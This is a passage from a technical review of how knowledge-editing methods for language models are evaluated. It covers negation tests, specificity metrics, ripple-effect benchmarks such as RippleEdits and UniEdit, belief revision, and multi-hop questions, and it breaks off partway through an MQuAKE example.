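Most of these figures are well below the rates at which the same models produced the target directly, but the scoring somewhat understates how often the edited models accept the statements. The researchers dropped statements that the model called true both before and after the edit, since those answers can't be attributed to the edit, but kept statements that went from true to false. Suppose the unedited model calls 20 of 100 statements true. After editing, it still calls 15 of those true, and it also calls 40 of the other 80 true. The edited model now accepts 55 of the 100 statements, but its score is 40 out of 85, or 47%. The effect is probably small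 for counterfactual edits, because an unedited model should call most of those statements false.

The test could also inflate scores because it contains no false statements, so a model that replied "True" to everything would score 100%. This may explain why EMMET, a close relative of MEMIT, scored 74.1% on MQuAKE with Qwen, although the model produced the target for only 38.2% of the same edits. Including statements of the old facts, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is French, would have exposed a model that always replies "True", because the edit makes those statements false.

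### The shortcut explanation

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* explains these results by comparing editing to an adversarial attack. In the standard example, adding faint noise to a picture of a panda causes an image classifier to label it a gibbon. The noise is meaningless to a person but exploits a shortcut inside the network. Editing also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. Its objective rewards "English" after Darrieux's name and contains nothing about when "English" would be wrong. The edit may therefore tie the name directly to the word, in which case it would matter little whether "is" or "is not" comes between them.

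One reason to expect something like this is that these models process text from left to right. At the last token of "Darrieux", the model has not yet received the "is" or "is not" that follows, so the key is identical for both prompts, and so is the value that the edit put there. Only later steps of the computation can take "not" into account. But the same is true of facts that the model learned in training, at least if it stores them the way Meng and colleagues propose, so this is no reason to think that edited facts are less sensitive to negation than ordinary ones.

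The true-or-false results are also some evidence that the edits did more than create an association between words. With seven of the nine methods, the edited Llama model accepted more than 60% of the new CounterFact statements, although the edits had not trained it to output "True". A general drift toward "True" could have produced part of this, which is another reason to include false statements in the test.

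### How unedited models handle negation

A failure on negated questions could mean that the edit stored no real fact, or that the model handles negation badly for any fact. The obvious control is to ask the same negated questions before editing and count how often the model repeats its original answer. The negation tables in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* do not include this control. The paper also excludes methods that supply the new fact when the question is asked, so it does not compare edited models with a model that has the fact in its prompt.

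Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) provide a partial control in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, which tested unedited models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a negation added. The eight models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Larger models also made this error, with Claude Sonnet 5 repeating its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

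Some of their prompts have the same form as those in the editing experiment, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not been edited, repeated its original answer on 86.5% of these prompts. The edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target after "not" in 67% to 77% of CounterFact cases and 83% to 89% of zsRE cases. So an unedited model of nearly the same kind did no better than the edited ones.

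The comparison is loose because the Llama versions and the questions differ, and Yoon and colleagues also used "isn't", "never" and "by no means". On another set of factual questions, the same unedited model repeated its answer in only 57% of cases. But Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they initially gave it a high probability. Editing methods push the target's probability very high, as ROME's results on CounterFact showed, so edited facts might do badly under negation for this reason alone.

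A model can answer wrongly even when the "not" in a prompt has affected its output. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six unedited open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and its positive counterpart. On the negated prompts, the models rated the right answer as more likely than the wrong one only 45% to 58% of the time. Yet adding the negation shifted the odds toward the right answer in 95% to 98% of pairs. Attention in the later layers worked against this shift, and disabling that attention raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. A tester could measure the same shift in an edited model by comparing the odds of "English" against "French" with and without "not".

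The wording of a negation also matters. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with the word "not", so results from a single "is not" template may not carry over to other phrasings. Editing does not easily fix models' problems with negation. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), an attempt to write 1,000 negated statements into models with AlphaEdit only slightly improved their detection of false claims in negated text.

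The negation results are therefore weak evidence that editing stores nothing. They do show that edited models are unreliable when a question contains "not", but unedited models are too. On Wiki-Counterfact, the same methods applied to the same models rarely produced the target after "not", and neither explanation accounts for this.

### Deciding whether a stored edit applies

Methods that store edits outside the weights, such as SERAC, need an explicit way to determine which questions an edit covers. If SERAC's memory contains an edit to Lindt's employer and someone asks about her birthplace, its classifier should classify the question as unrelated to the edit, so that the original model answers it.

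Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested whether existing benchmarks can reward that decision. Singh built an editor, INLAY, which leaves the model unchanged and stores each edit as a row in a table. To apply an edit, it raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens as the model writes. Singh could therefore run all three available actions on every question: recite the stored answer, let the model reason over the retrieved text, or abstain. The 1,689 questions came from CounterFact, WikiUpdate and MQuAKE, and Singh supplied the new fact as a triple, a passage of prose, or facts extracted from prose.

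Singh then compared two ways of choosing an action. An oracle picked whichever action worked best for each question. A one-line rule recited the stored answer where possible and otherwise let the model reason over the retrieved text. Both got 78.74% of the questions right, and they tied in all nine combinations of dataset and format. Both scored only 42.8% on WikiUpdate's prose passages, so easy questions don't explain the tie. Abstaining gave the right answer on 19 questions, but another action also did on each of them.

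This happens because the questions all ask for the new answer, so the original model's belief is normally wrong. To confirm this, Singh deleted a question's own edit from the table for a random half of the sample. The oracle then beat the rule by 4.2 percentage points, and abstaining was the only right action on 52 questions. The advantage was 7.85 points on questions whose edit was missing and 0.25 points on the rest. The gain is modest given that abstaining had become the correct policy for half the questions. Presumably the original model often didn't know the answer either, so leaving the question to it did not help.

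CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts can test the decision, because abstaining is right on them, but the 1,689 questions leave them out. Singh's conclusion that current benchmarks cannot measure the decision at all goes too far for this reason. Singh's appendix shows INLAY making mistakes on these prompts, preserving only 82% to 83% of the neighbouring answers on each of three models over 5,000 CounterFact records. The result therefore applies to questions that test whether an edit took hold, and on a benchmark made up only of those, a classifier can't score better by rejecting anything.

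INLAY seems to have more trouble with questions about other relations of the same subject than with questions about neighbours. In a separate test, it applied a stored edit in about 97% of the cases where it should have abstained. Checking that the question concerned the stored relation as well as the stored subject reduced this only to 67%.

Singh, an independent researcher and the study's only author, discloses two bugs in its code. One left the relation check off in the runs that produced the RippleEdits scores, and fixing it changed those scores by at most 0.003. Singh reports that neither bug changed a headline result by more than noise. The central argument doesn't depend much on the code because it follows from the content of the questions.

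### Unrelated facts after a mention of the edit

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test whether an edit affects other facts, but they never include the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that these prompts therefore miss a side effect. They used ROME to make GPT-2-medium place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre beforehand, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this the problem of "loud facts".

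Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French. The table gives the share of prompts on which the old object remained more probable than the new one:

| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
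| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models' scores provide a control that the negation experiment lacks. They show that the added sentence alone makes a model more likely to give the wrong answer, and that editing with ROME or MEMIT makes this effect much stronger. With GPT-J, ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 points below it on CounterFact+. Capped fine-tuning scores no better than ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact, but it beats both on CounterFact+. Each test followed a single edit.

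### Scores that assume what the model knew

Liu and colleagues question the specificity scores. zsRE, for example, compares the edited model's output with a listed answer, but this measures preservation only if the unedited model would have given that answer.

They sampled 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, put them to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had a small language model, gpt-5-nano, judge whether each response agreed with the listed answer. Only about 33% did. The same unedited model's token accuracy, measured the usual way with teacher forcing, was 40.6% on the questions where its own response agreed with the listed answer and 37.6% on the rest.

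The score therefore hardly depends on whether the model knows the answer. Teacher forcing is one likely reason, because once the model is given "Massachusetts", it may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. CounterFact does somewhat better. The model's response agreed with the listed answer for 51% of its questions. The old object scored higher than the new one in 97.6% of those cases, but also in 81.2% of the others.

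Token accuracy can rise while the model's behaviour changes a great deal. After MEMIT made 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama at its usual settings, token accuracy on the unrelated questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, although the model's most probable next token had changed on 56% of them. The edits may have trained the model to answer with a bare name or date, as the listed answers do.

### Comparing the model before and after

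Liu and colleagues propose to drop the listed answers and compare the model's output before and after the edit. For an unrelated question, let *P*(*w*) be the probability that the unedited model gives to *w* as its next token, and *P*\*(*w*) the probability after the edit. Let *S*ₖ and *S*ₖ\* be the sets of the *k* most probable tokens before and after. The two measures are

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\sum_{w}P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^{*}(w)}\qquad\qquad \text{overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^{*}|}{k}$$

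The KL divergence on the left is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the distributions differ more. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used it in 2023. Liu and colleagues treat it as a baseline and add the overlap because a percentage is easier to interpret.

Suppose that the prompt "Tomas Birk works for" has only three possible next tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
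|---|---|---|
| Orvel | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Tessam | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Birk passes CounterFact's neighbourhood test, because Orvel is still more likely than Tessam. But the edit tripled the probability of Tessam, and the new measures detect this. The KL divergence is about 0.12. The top-1 overlap is 100%, since Orvel stays in first place, but the top-2 overlap is 50%, because Tessam replaced "the" in second place.

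To test the measures, Liu and colleagues varied λ, the weight MEMIT gives to the facts to keep, from 150 to 1.5 million. On CounterFact, the score from the usual comparison of old and new object stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while the top-1 overlap rose from 74.1% to 95.4%. This test is a little circular because λ penalises changes in the model's internal outputs, which should also limit the changes in the final output that top-1 overlap measures.

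Liu and colleagues' comparison of ten editing methods is more persuasive. If specificity is a stable property of a method, the methods should rank similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.09 for the customary scores and 0.97 for the top-1 overlap. AlphaEdit nearly equalled MEMIT on CounterFact's customary score (87.2% against 87.7%) but preserved the most probable token less often (71.2% against 76.8%). WISE preserved it in 97.7% of cases, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded, so a high overlap may mean that a method changed very little.

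Both measures use only the first token after the question, so they miss errors later in the answer. They also count a change of format as a loss. If an edited model replies "Orvel" where it used to reply "The company Orvel", the top token has changed even though the answer still names the same company.

More fundamentally, the comparison does not show whether a change was warranted. The distance is large when the city of Lindt's employer changes from Graz to Lyon, as it should after the edit. It may be just as large when Birk's employer changes from Orvel to Tessam, but this is *over-spreading*, a change that the edit gives no reason to make. With negated questions, the score can reward a wrong answer. A model that completes "Mara Lindt does not work for" with "Tessam" both before and after the edit gets full marks, even though the edit has made that answer false.

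Wang and colleagues also define specificity as giving the same output as the unedited model, but only on questions that depend on unrelated knowledge. Either definition works only after someone has established which facts the edit should not change.

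## Which other facts an edit should change

Even for the invented graph, listing the answers that an edit should change requires several choices, and with real facts those choices affect the scores.

### Dependent facts defined

Let *G* be the stored triples, F1 to F8. Keep the earlier rules, that a person has one employer and that a chief chemist works for the company, and add that a company has one location and one chief chemist. The edit adds a new triple *f*\*, (Mara Lindt, works for, Tessam), and removes the set *X* of stored triples that cannot be true alongside it, here F1 and F5. The new graph is

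$$G^{*}=(G\setminus X)\cup\{f^{*}\}$$

A graph and the rules together can entail a statement, rule it out, or leave it undetermined. A *dependent fact* is a statement whose status differs between *G* and *G*\*.

| Statement | Status before the edit | Status after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lindt's employer is based in Lyon | ruled out | entailed |
| Lindt is Orvel's chief chemist (F5) | entailed | ruled out |
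| Lindt and Birk work for the same company | entailed | ruled out |
| Lindt is Tessam's chief chemist | ruled out | undetermined |
| Birk is Orvel's chief chemist | ruled out | undetermined |
| Lindt was born in Porto (F4) | entailed | entailed |

Every row except the last is a dependent fact. In the undetermined rows, a question such as "Who is Orvel's chief chemist now?" has no answer to list, so a benchmark that needs one listed answer per question has to leave it out.

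The contents of *X* are also a choice. Removing F5 restores consistency, but so would dropping the rule that a chief chemist works for the company, since Lindt might advise Orvel under contract. Philosophers study this problem as *belief revision*. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classical answer, that we should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, but adds that no single theory of how to pick those beliefs has won acceptance. Here F5 is the one to remove, because a general rule about companies seems to have more of both than one person's job title.

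Other consequences are only probable. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, give the example of Lionel Messi's move to Inter Miami, which might change both the league he plays in and his country of residence. The league follows from the team, but the country is only very likely, since a footballer could live across a border. Hase and colleagues mention the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate, which should change one's confidence that it is venomous, though it is hard to say by how much.

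### Association inside the model

Editing one fact can also change the model's answer about another because the model represents the two facts similarly, whether or not one depends on the other. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measure this similarity before any edit. They take the model's internal state at the last token of each fact's subject, at the deepest of the layers thought to store facts, and compute the cosine between the two states, which is 1 when the states point in the same direction.

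Baser and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs, each with one edited fact and one fact left alone, using three models and five editing methods. The rank correlation between the score and the size of the change in the second fact was between 0.70 and 0.92. For an older measure based on gradients, it was between 0.31 and 0.69. They picked the pairs to cover a wide range of change sizes, which probably makes these correlations higher than they would be for a random sample.

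The score predicts whether an edit will change an answer, but not whether the answer should change. The prompts "Mara Lindt works for" and "Mara Lindt was born in" have a score of 1 because the model's state at the end of her name is the same for both, as it was for "is" and "is not", but the edit should not change her birthplace. The prompt "The employees of Tessam include" has a different subject and may well score much lower, although the edit should change its answer.

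Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found a similar mismatch in GPT-J. They used five methods to edit one fact at a time, then checked neighbouring facts. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5% of the dependent facts but also turned 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. This damage was more common among facts closer to the edit in the model's key space, while dependent facts were updated correctly most often at a moderate distance. Edits therefore spread to closely associated facts largely regardless of whether those facts should change.

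### The six kinds of probe in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, an early attempt to test many kinds of dependent fact together. They define an edit's *ripple effect* as all the triples that the model would have to add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit, and the edit's severity as the number of those triples. Moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and many other facts, while giving the musician Prince another sibling is mild.

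The benchmark covers facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. It sorts its probes by six criteria, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince:

| Criterion | After Prince's edit | After Lindt's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | Tessam's employees include Lindt |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Lindt's employer is based in Lyon |
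| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | none, since no triple has Lindt as its object |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson's siblings include Carminowe | "Dr M. Lindt" works for Tessam |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | none, since Lindt has one employer |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Lindt was born in Porto |

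The edited model's answers should change under the first four criteria and stay the same under the last two. The first kind of compositionality adds a fact about the edit's new object, and the second adds a fact that leads to the edited subject. Some datasets, such as MQuAKE, consist of questions that chain facts in this way.

Cohen and colleagues built the probes from Wikidata, a public database of triples, using 54 relations. For each relation, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it (for "mother", these include sibling, aunt and uncle) and wrote a rule for deriving each new answer. They used these dependent relations for the logical generalisation probes and all the subject's other relations for the relation specificity probes. For the compositionality probes, they used code to join the edit to each triple that starts at the new object or ends at the edited subject. They took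 aliases from Wikidata and wrote templates by hand to turn the triples into sentences.

The abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the paper's subset counts add up to 4,000. Half are real facts that were added to Wikidata or changed there after July 2022. The other half are false, with 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about subjects with frequently viewed Wikipedia pages. In one false edit, Bill Gates is married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. Each edit has between 19 and 27 probes on average.

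### Gaps in the probes

The answer listed for each probe should be true after the edit. The definition of a ripple effect also includes deletions, but the probes do not test them directly. A model could pass every probe in the right-hand column above and still say that Lindt is Orvel's chief chemist.

Joining triples by code can even produce a wrong answer. Suppose the database stored F5 in reverse, as (Orvel, has chief chemist, Mara Lindt). The compositionality II recipe would join this to the edit, ask who employs Orvel's chief chemist, and list Tessam as the answer. But the edit has made F5 false, and whoever now holds the post works for Orvel. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 probes by hand and judged all of them sound. Their check would not catch this error, because by "sound" they meant that the entity types fit the relation, so that no probe asks for the capital of a person.

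The hand-made lists raise a harder problem, which the Prince example shows. Cohen and colleagues' table of criteria treats his mother as a fact that a new sibling should not affect. But they also give a rule that siblings have the same mother, and they use it to derive a new answer. Both treatments are defensible, because the edit doesn't specify whether Carminowe is a half-brother or shares a mother with Prince. If they share a mother, she could be either Prince's original mother or Carminowe's.

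Wikidata is also incomplete, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. If it has no location for Tessam, no probe covers the city of Lindt's employer. If it lists one of Prince's siblings but omits another, a model that names the omitted sibling gets no credit. Facts far from the edit are also untested. Changing the capital of France should not affect Poland's population, for example, but Cohen and colleagues see no automatic way to decide which distant facts an edit should affect.

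### Which probes count

A model might give a wrong answer about Lyon because the edit didn't take hold, or because it never knew that Tessam is in Lyon. To rule out these causes, Cohen and colleagues keep an edit only if the edited model gives the new object when asked directly, and keep a probe only if the model knew the supporting facts before the edit. For the Lindt edit, the model must answer "Tessam" for F1 after the edit and must have known F7 before it.

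After filtering, an average of 801 of the 2,000 recent edits and 33% of the probes remained for GPT-J. On the subset about popular subjects, 76% of the probes remained, because models store more facts about famous people.

### Results in 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND (a method that trains a second network to make edits) on models with up to 20 billion weights. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. Those averages include subject aliasing, on which every method scored at least 86.8% and which is close to a paraphrase test. On GPT-2, averaged over the three subsets, the harder criteria came out much lower:

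| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

A simple baseline did better than any of them. It left the weights unchanged and put the new fact before the question, introduced by "Imagine that". On the random subset, LLaMA with 7 billion weights scored 82.5% with this prompt and 48.7% after ROME's edits. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, scored 81.0% and 58.3%. So these models could infer many of the consequences when the prompt stated the new fact, and much of the failure after a weight edit must come from how the edit stores the fact.

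After ROME's edits, LLaMA gave the original object in only 20.5% of 200 failures. It gave another wrong answer in 34.5% and declined to answer, with words such as "unknown", in 45%. When the new fact was in the prompt, 71% of the failures were non-answers like these. The scoring counts "unknown" as an error, but if the edit gives Prince an extra sibling and the question is about his mother, "unknown" may be the most reasonable reply.

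### Methods scored on different edits

Because an edit is graded only if it first takes hold, each method is graded on its own set of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares models that generate text by filling in masked words with ordinary left-to-right models. Of 100 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects, between 18 and 99 took hold, depending on the model and method.

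Park and Jo devised a correction to help MEMIT insert longer answers into the masked models. For a model called Dream, it raised the number of successful edits from 20 to 70, but the score for logical generalisation fell from 0.50 to 0.22. On the edits that succeeded both with and without the correction, the score was 0.50 either way. This is good evidence that comparing the overall scores was misleading, but only weak evidence that the correction doesn't harm propagation, because only eight such edits had usable probes, and only nine for a second model, LLaDA.

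Suppose method A succeeds on 20 easy edits and propagates 10 of them. Method B succeeds on the same 20 and propagates the same 10, but it also succeeds on 50 harder edits and propagates 5 of those.

| Method | Edits that took hold | Edits that propagated | Share of successful edits | Share of all 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 70 | 15 | 21% | 15% |

Method B does at least as well on every edit, yet its filtered score is far lower. The share calculated over all 100 edits ranks the methods correctly, but it doesn't separate failures to insert a fact from failures to spread it to related facts. Reporting both shares would avoid both problems.

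The 2023 comparison between weight editing and prompting has the same weakness, because Cohen and colleagues filtered the edits separately for each method. A gap of more than 30 points would probably persist in a fairer test, but their figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### The same edits for every method

In August 2026, Singh ran a comparison without this problem, using the same 100 RippleEdits edits for each method. "Changed" below covers the probes whose answers should change and "kept" those whose answers should not. All figures are percentages:

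| Method | GPT-J overall | GPT-J changed | GPT-J kept | Qwen2.5-7B overall | Qwen changed | Qwen kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 17.0 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| WISE | 34.3 | 47.7 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 22.5 | 31.3 | 5.1 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
| Retrieval into the prompt | 39.6 | 45.7 | 27.6 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 40.8 |

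Retrieval has the best overall score on both models. ROME gets some dependent facts right but loses so many others that, on Qwen, its overall score is slightly below that of the unedited model. CounterFact's scores would not show this tradeoff.

All the scores are far below those of 2023. The unedited models got only 17% and 37% on facts that no edit should touch, so the test evidently includes facts they had never learned. The "kept" column therefore reflects what a model had learned before editing as well as what the edit preserved. Singh also tested WISE differently, letting its edits accumulate but resetting the model after each edit for the other methods. Even so, Ren and colleagues reached the same conclusion using different tests, in which a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight-editing method under every condition they tried.

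### UniEdit's chains of facts

RippleEdits depends on hand-written rules for 54 relations. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rules with a test of graph structure, which made it possible to build 311,000 entries across 25 domains from about 2,400 relations.

Their method samples a Wikidata triple as the edit and extends it into a chain by adding neighbouring triples. It then picks one entity in the chain as the answer, and a language model writes a question whose clues lead to that entity. If the chain contains the whole edited triple, the question tests *generality*, so its answer should reflect the edit. If it contains only part of the triple or none of it, the question tests locality. The chain from Lindt through Tessam to Lyon would give a generality question, while a question about her birthplace would test locality.

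This rule would make F5 a locality question because it shares only its subject with the edit, even though the edit makes F5 false. Such conflicts rarely arise in UniEdit, because its edits are Wikidata triples and so should already agree with the rest of the database. But a true edit can still conflict with a model's wrong answers to other questions. Locality here means giving the same answer as before the edit, so a model loses points if the edit causes it to stop giving one of those wrong answers.

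The table shows part of Chen and colleagues' results, in percent. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | GPT-J generality | GPT-J locality | Llama-3.1-8B generality | Llama-3.1-8B locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.0 | 100 | 51.8 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.3 | 96.4 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 97.6 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.3 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
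| SERAC | 81.3 | 86.6 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 79.1 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

On Llama, ROME's edits did not improve generality, and plain fine-tuning beat both ROME and AlphaEdit. The generality questions include simple rephrasings, so even these scores may overstate how well a method spreads an edit. SERAC and IKE score far higher than the other methods but disturb more unrelated answers. Both also benefit from examples, which IKE has in its prompt and SERAC trains on. When Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on one domain at a time, its generality dropped considerably.

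The choice of probes probably explains much of the apparent conflict between ROME's 95% locality on UniEdit and the 64.7% of facts that Huang and colleagues saw break. Huang and colleagues tested other facts about the edited subject, which are the most vulnerable to damage, while many of UniEdit's locality questions share only a relation with the edit, or nothing at all.

### Writing the consequences into the weights

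The best evidence that weight editing can improve here comes from Huang and colleagues' own method, JNO (joint neighbourhood optimisation). JNO first builds a neighbourhood of related facts for each edit. It uses rules mined from Wikidata to find the facts that should change. For example, if the US president changes from Biden to Trump, the first lady changes from Jill Biden to Melania Trump. It lists other facts about the same subject, such as the capital, as facts to preserve.

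JNO then plans all the changes together. For the edit and each dependent fact, it has a key *k* and looks for a value *v* to store, by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^{*}\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes each value produce its new answer *o*\*. The second keeps the value close to the layer's current output, *Wk*, and is stricter when *d* is large, meaning that the key closely resembles the key of a fact to preserve. The third pulls two values together when their keys are close, meaning that *s* is large. Producing very different outputs for nearly identical keys would require a large change to the matrix, and large changes do more damage. If the planned values still fail to produce the new answers, JNO rejects the edit.

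Huang and colleagues made 839 edits from RippleEdits' popular subset in batches of ten, letting them accumulate in one model. They gave the rival methods the same neighbourhoods to write. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, in percent, with the two kinds of compositionality combined:

| Criterion | ROME | Best rival | JNO | JNO with no refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 53.8 | 63.1 | 72.1 | 66.4 |
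| Compositionality | 37.3 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2 | 68.5 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| Relation specificity | 36.1 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 66.5 |
| Preservation | 36.1 | 49.7 | 63.8 | 57.2 |

JNO refused 3.7% of the edits. The scores include the refused edits, so this is not another case of the selection effect. Refusals improve the scores anyway, presumably because a bad edit damages other edits stored in the same model. Without refusals, JNO still leads on every criterion except aliasing.

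These gains help anyone who wants correct answers, but they are weaker evidence of propagation. JNO receives the dependent facts and writes them into the model, so a right answer about the first lady doesn't show that the model derived it from the new president. The rules come from Wikidata, as do RippleEdits' probes, although Huang and colleagues kept the test questions themselves out of the process. They suggest holding back some dependent facts as a stricter test. They also point out that two updates can agree on every fact in a neighbourhood and still disagree on one outside it, so success on the neighbourhood doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. No other method in their main comparison puts the new fact in the prompt, so whether JNO would match retrieval is an open question.

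Stored conclusions can also become outdated. If an editor writes "Lindt's employer is based in Lyon" into the weights and that employer, Tessam, later moves to Nantes, someone has to find and change that sentence too.

### Whether a good edit must propagate

All these benchmarks assume that an edit is incomplete until the facts that depend on it change too. The argument is that an edited model should accurately describe a world in which the new fact is true. In that world, Lindt's employer is in Lyon. The model already has the other facts it needs to infer this, so if it names Tessam as her employer and Graz as the city, its answers contradict each other and the edit has failed at its purpose.

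The claim about purpose fits someone who wants an up-to-date assistant better than it fits a researcher who edits a model to find out where it stores facts. Hase and colleagues also ask whether a language model is like an agent with one set of beliefs, a simulator that expresses different people's beliefs in different contexts, or a database. A database isn't expected to update itself. Its curators are responsible for keeping it consistent, so on that view JNO does what a curator should do.

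The claim that the model could work out the answer is mostly sound for the probes that pass Cohen and colleagues' filters, as the success of prompting shows. But the filters check only individual facts, and Hase and colleagues observe that two rational reasoners can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their background beliefs differ. They know of no work on editing that takes a model's background beliefs into account when judging its answers. Making beliefs consistent also takes computation, which leaves an agent with less for its other goals.

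The most doubtful premise is that the edited world has definite answers. It does in the Lindt example, which has eight facts and fixed rules, but Hase and colleagues give cases in which it doesn't. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be from the United States, Canada, or another country. If Britain's prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we couldn't tell where the new home was.

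CounterFact's first record raises the same difficulty. If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English, was she still French? She might have grown up in France in a family that spoke English, or she might have been a foreigner who made her career there. A rational reasoner would weigh the two possibilities by how likely each seemed beforehand:

$$P(\text{French}\mid\text{English})=\frac{P(\text{French and English})}{P(\text{French and English})+P(\text{not French and English})}$$

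Suppose one model gave the first possibility a probability of 0.02 and the second 0.03. After the edit, it should be 40% confident that Darrieux was French. Another model that started with 0.04 and 0.01 should be 80% confident. The two models would give opposite answers if asked whether she was French, yes or no, and both would be reasoning correctly.

The formula also treats the edit as new information about the real Darrieux. Someone could instead read it as a supposition, which is how a model is meant to read the words "Imagine that", and ask what else would have been different. Philosophers since David Lewis have tried to answer such questions by looking for the possible world most similar to ours in which the supposition is true. Hase and colleagues note that for many suppositions nobody can say which world that is. An edit is only a sentence, with no source, evidence or indication of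 which reading is intended.

Hase and colleagues built a test in which the correct effects of an edit can be calculated. They generated noisy sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. For any edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should then have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, so a badly chosen answer key can't explain its failure to update related facts. However, the test covers only a small model in a simplified, artificial world.

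It is much easier to work out which other facts an edit should change when the edited fact is true. For example, when a prime minister actually moves out of Downing Street, a tester can look up the new address.

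## Whether a model reasons with the edited fact

The question "In which country is Mara Lindt's employer based?" doesn't mention Orvel, Tessam or any city. To answer it from the invented graph, a model has to find her employer, then the company's city, then the country. Editing her employer from Orvel to Tessam changes the correct answer from Austria to France.

Researchers call each of these steps a *hop*, and they call an entity that links two hops, such as Tessam or Lyon, a *bridge*. The edit supplies only the new employer. The model already contained F7 and F8, which lead from Tessam to France.

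The edit doesn't contain the word "France", so a model can't answer this question by repeating the edited fact. The lookup table that scored 100% on CounterFact-style probes still returns "Austria". But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the edit failed, since many models chain facts poorly even before editing.

### MQuAKE

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQUAKE*, built a benchmark entirely from questions like this. One of its records has these parts:

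| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Edits | WALL-E's creator: Andrew Stanton → James Watt; University of Glasgow's headquarters: Glasgow → Beijing |
| Old chain | WALL-E, Andrew Stanton, Pixar, Emeryville |
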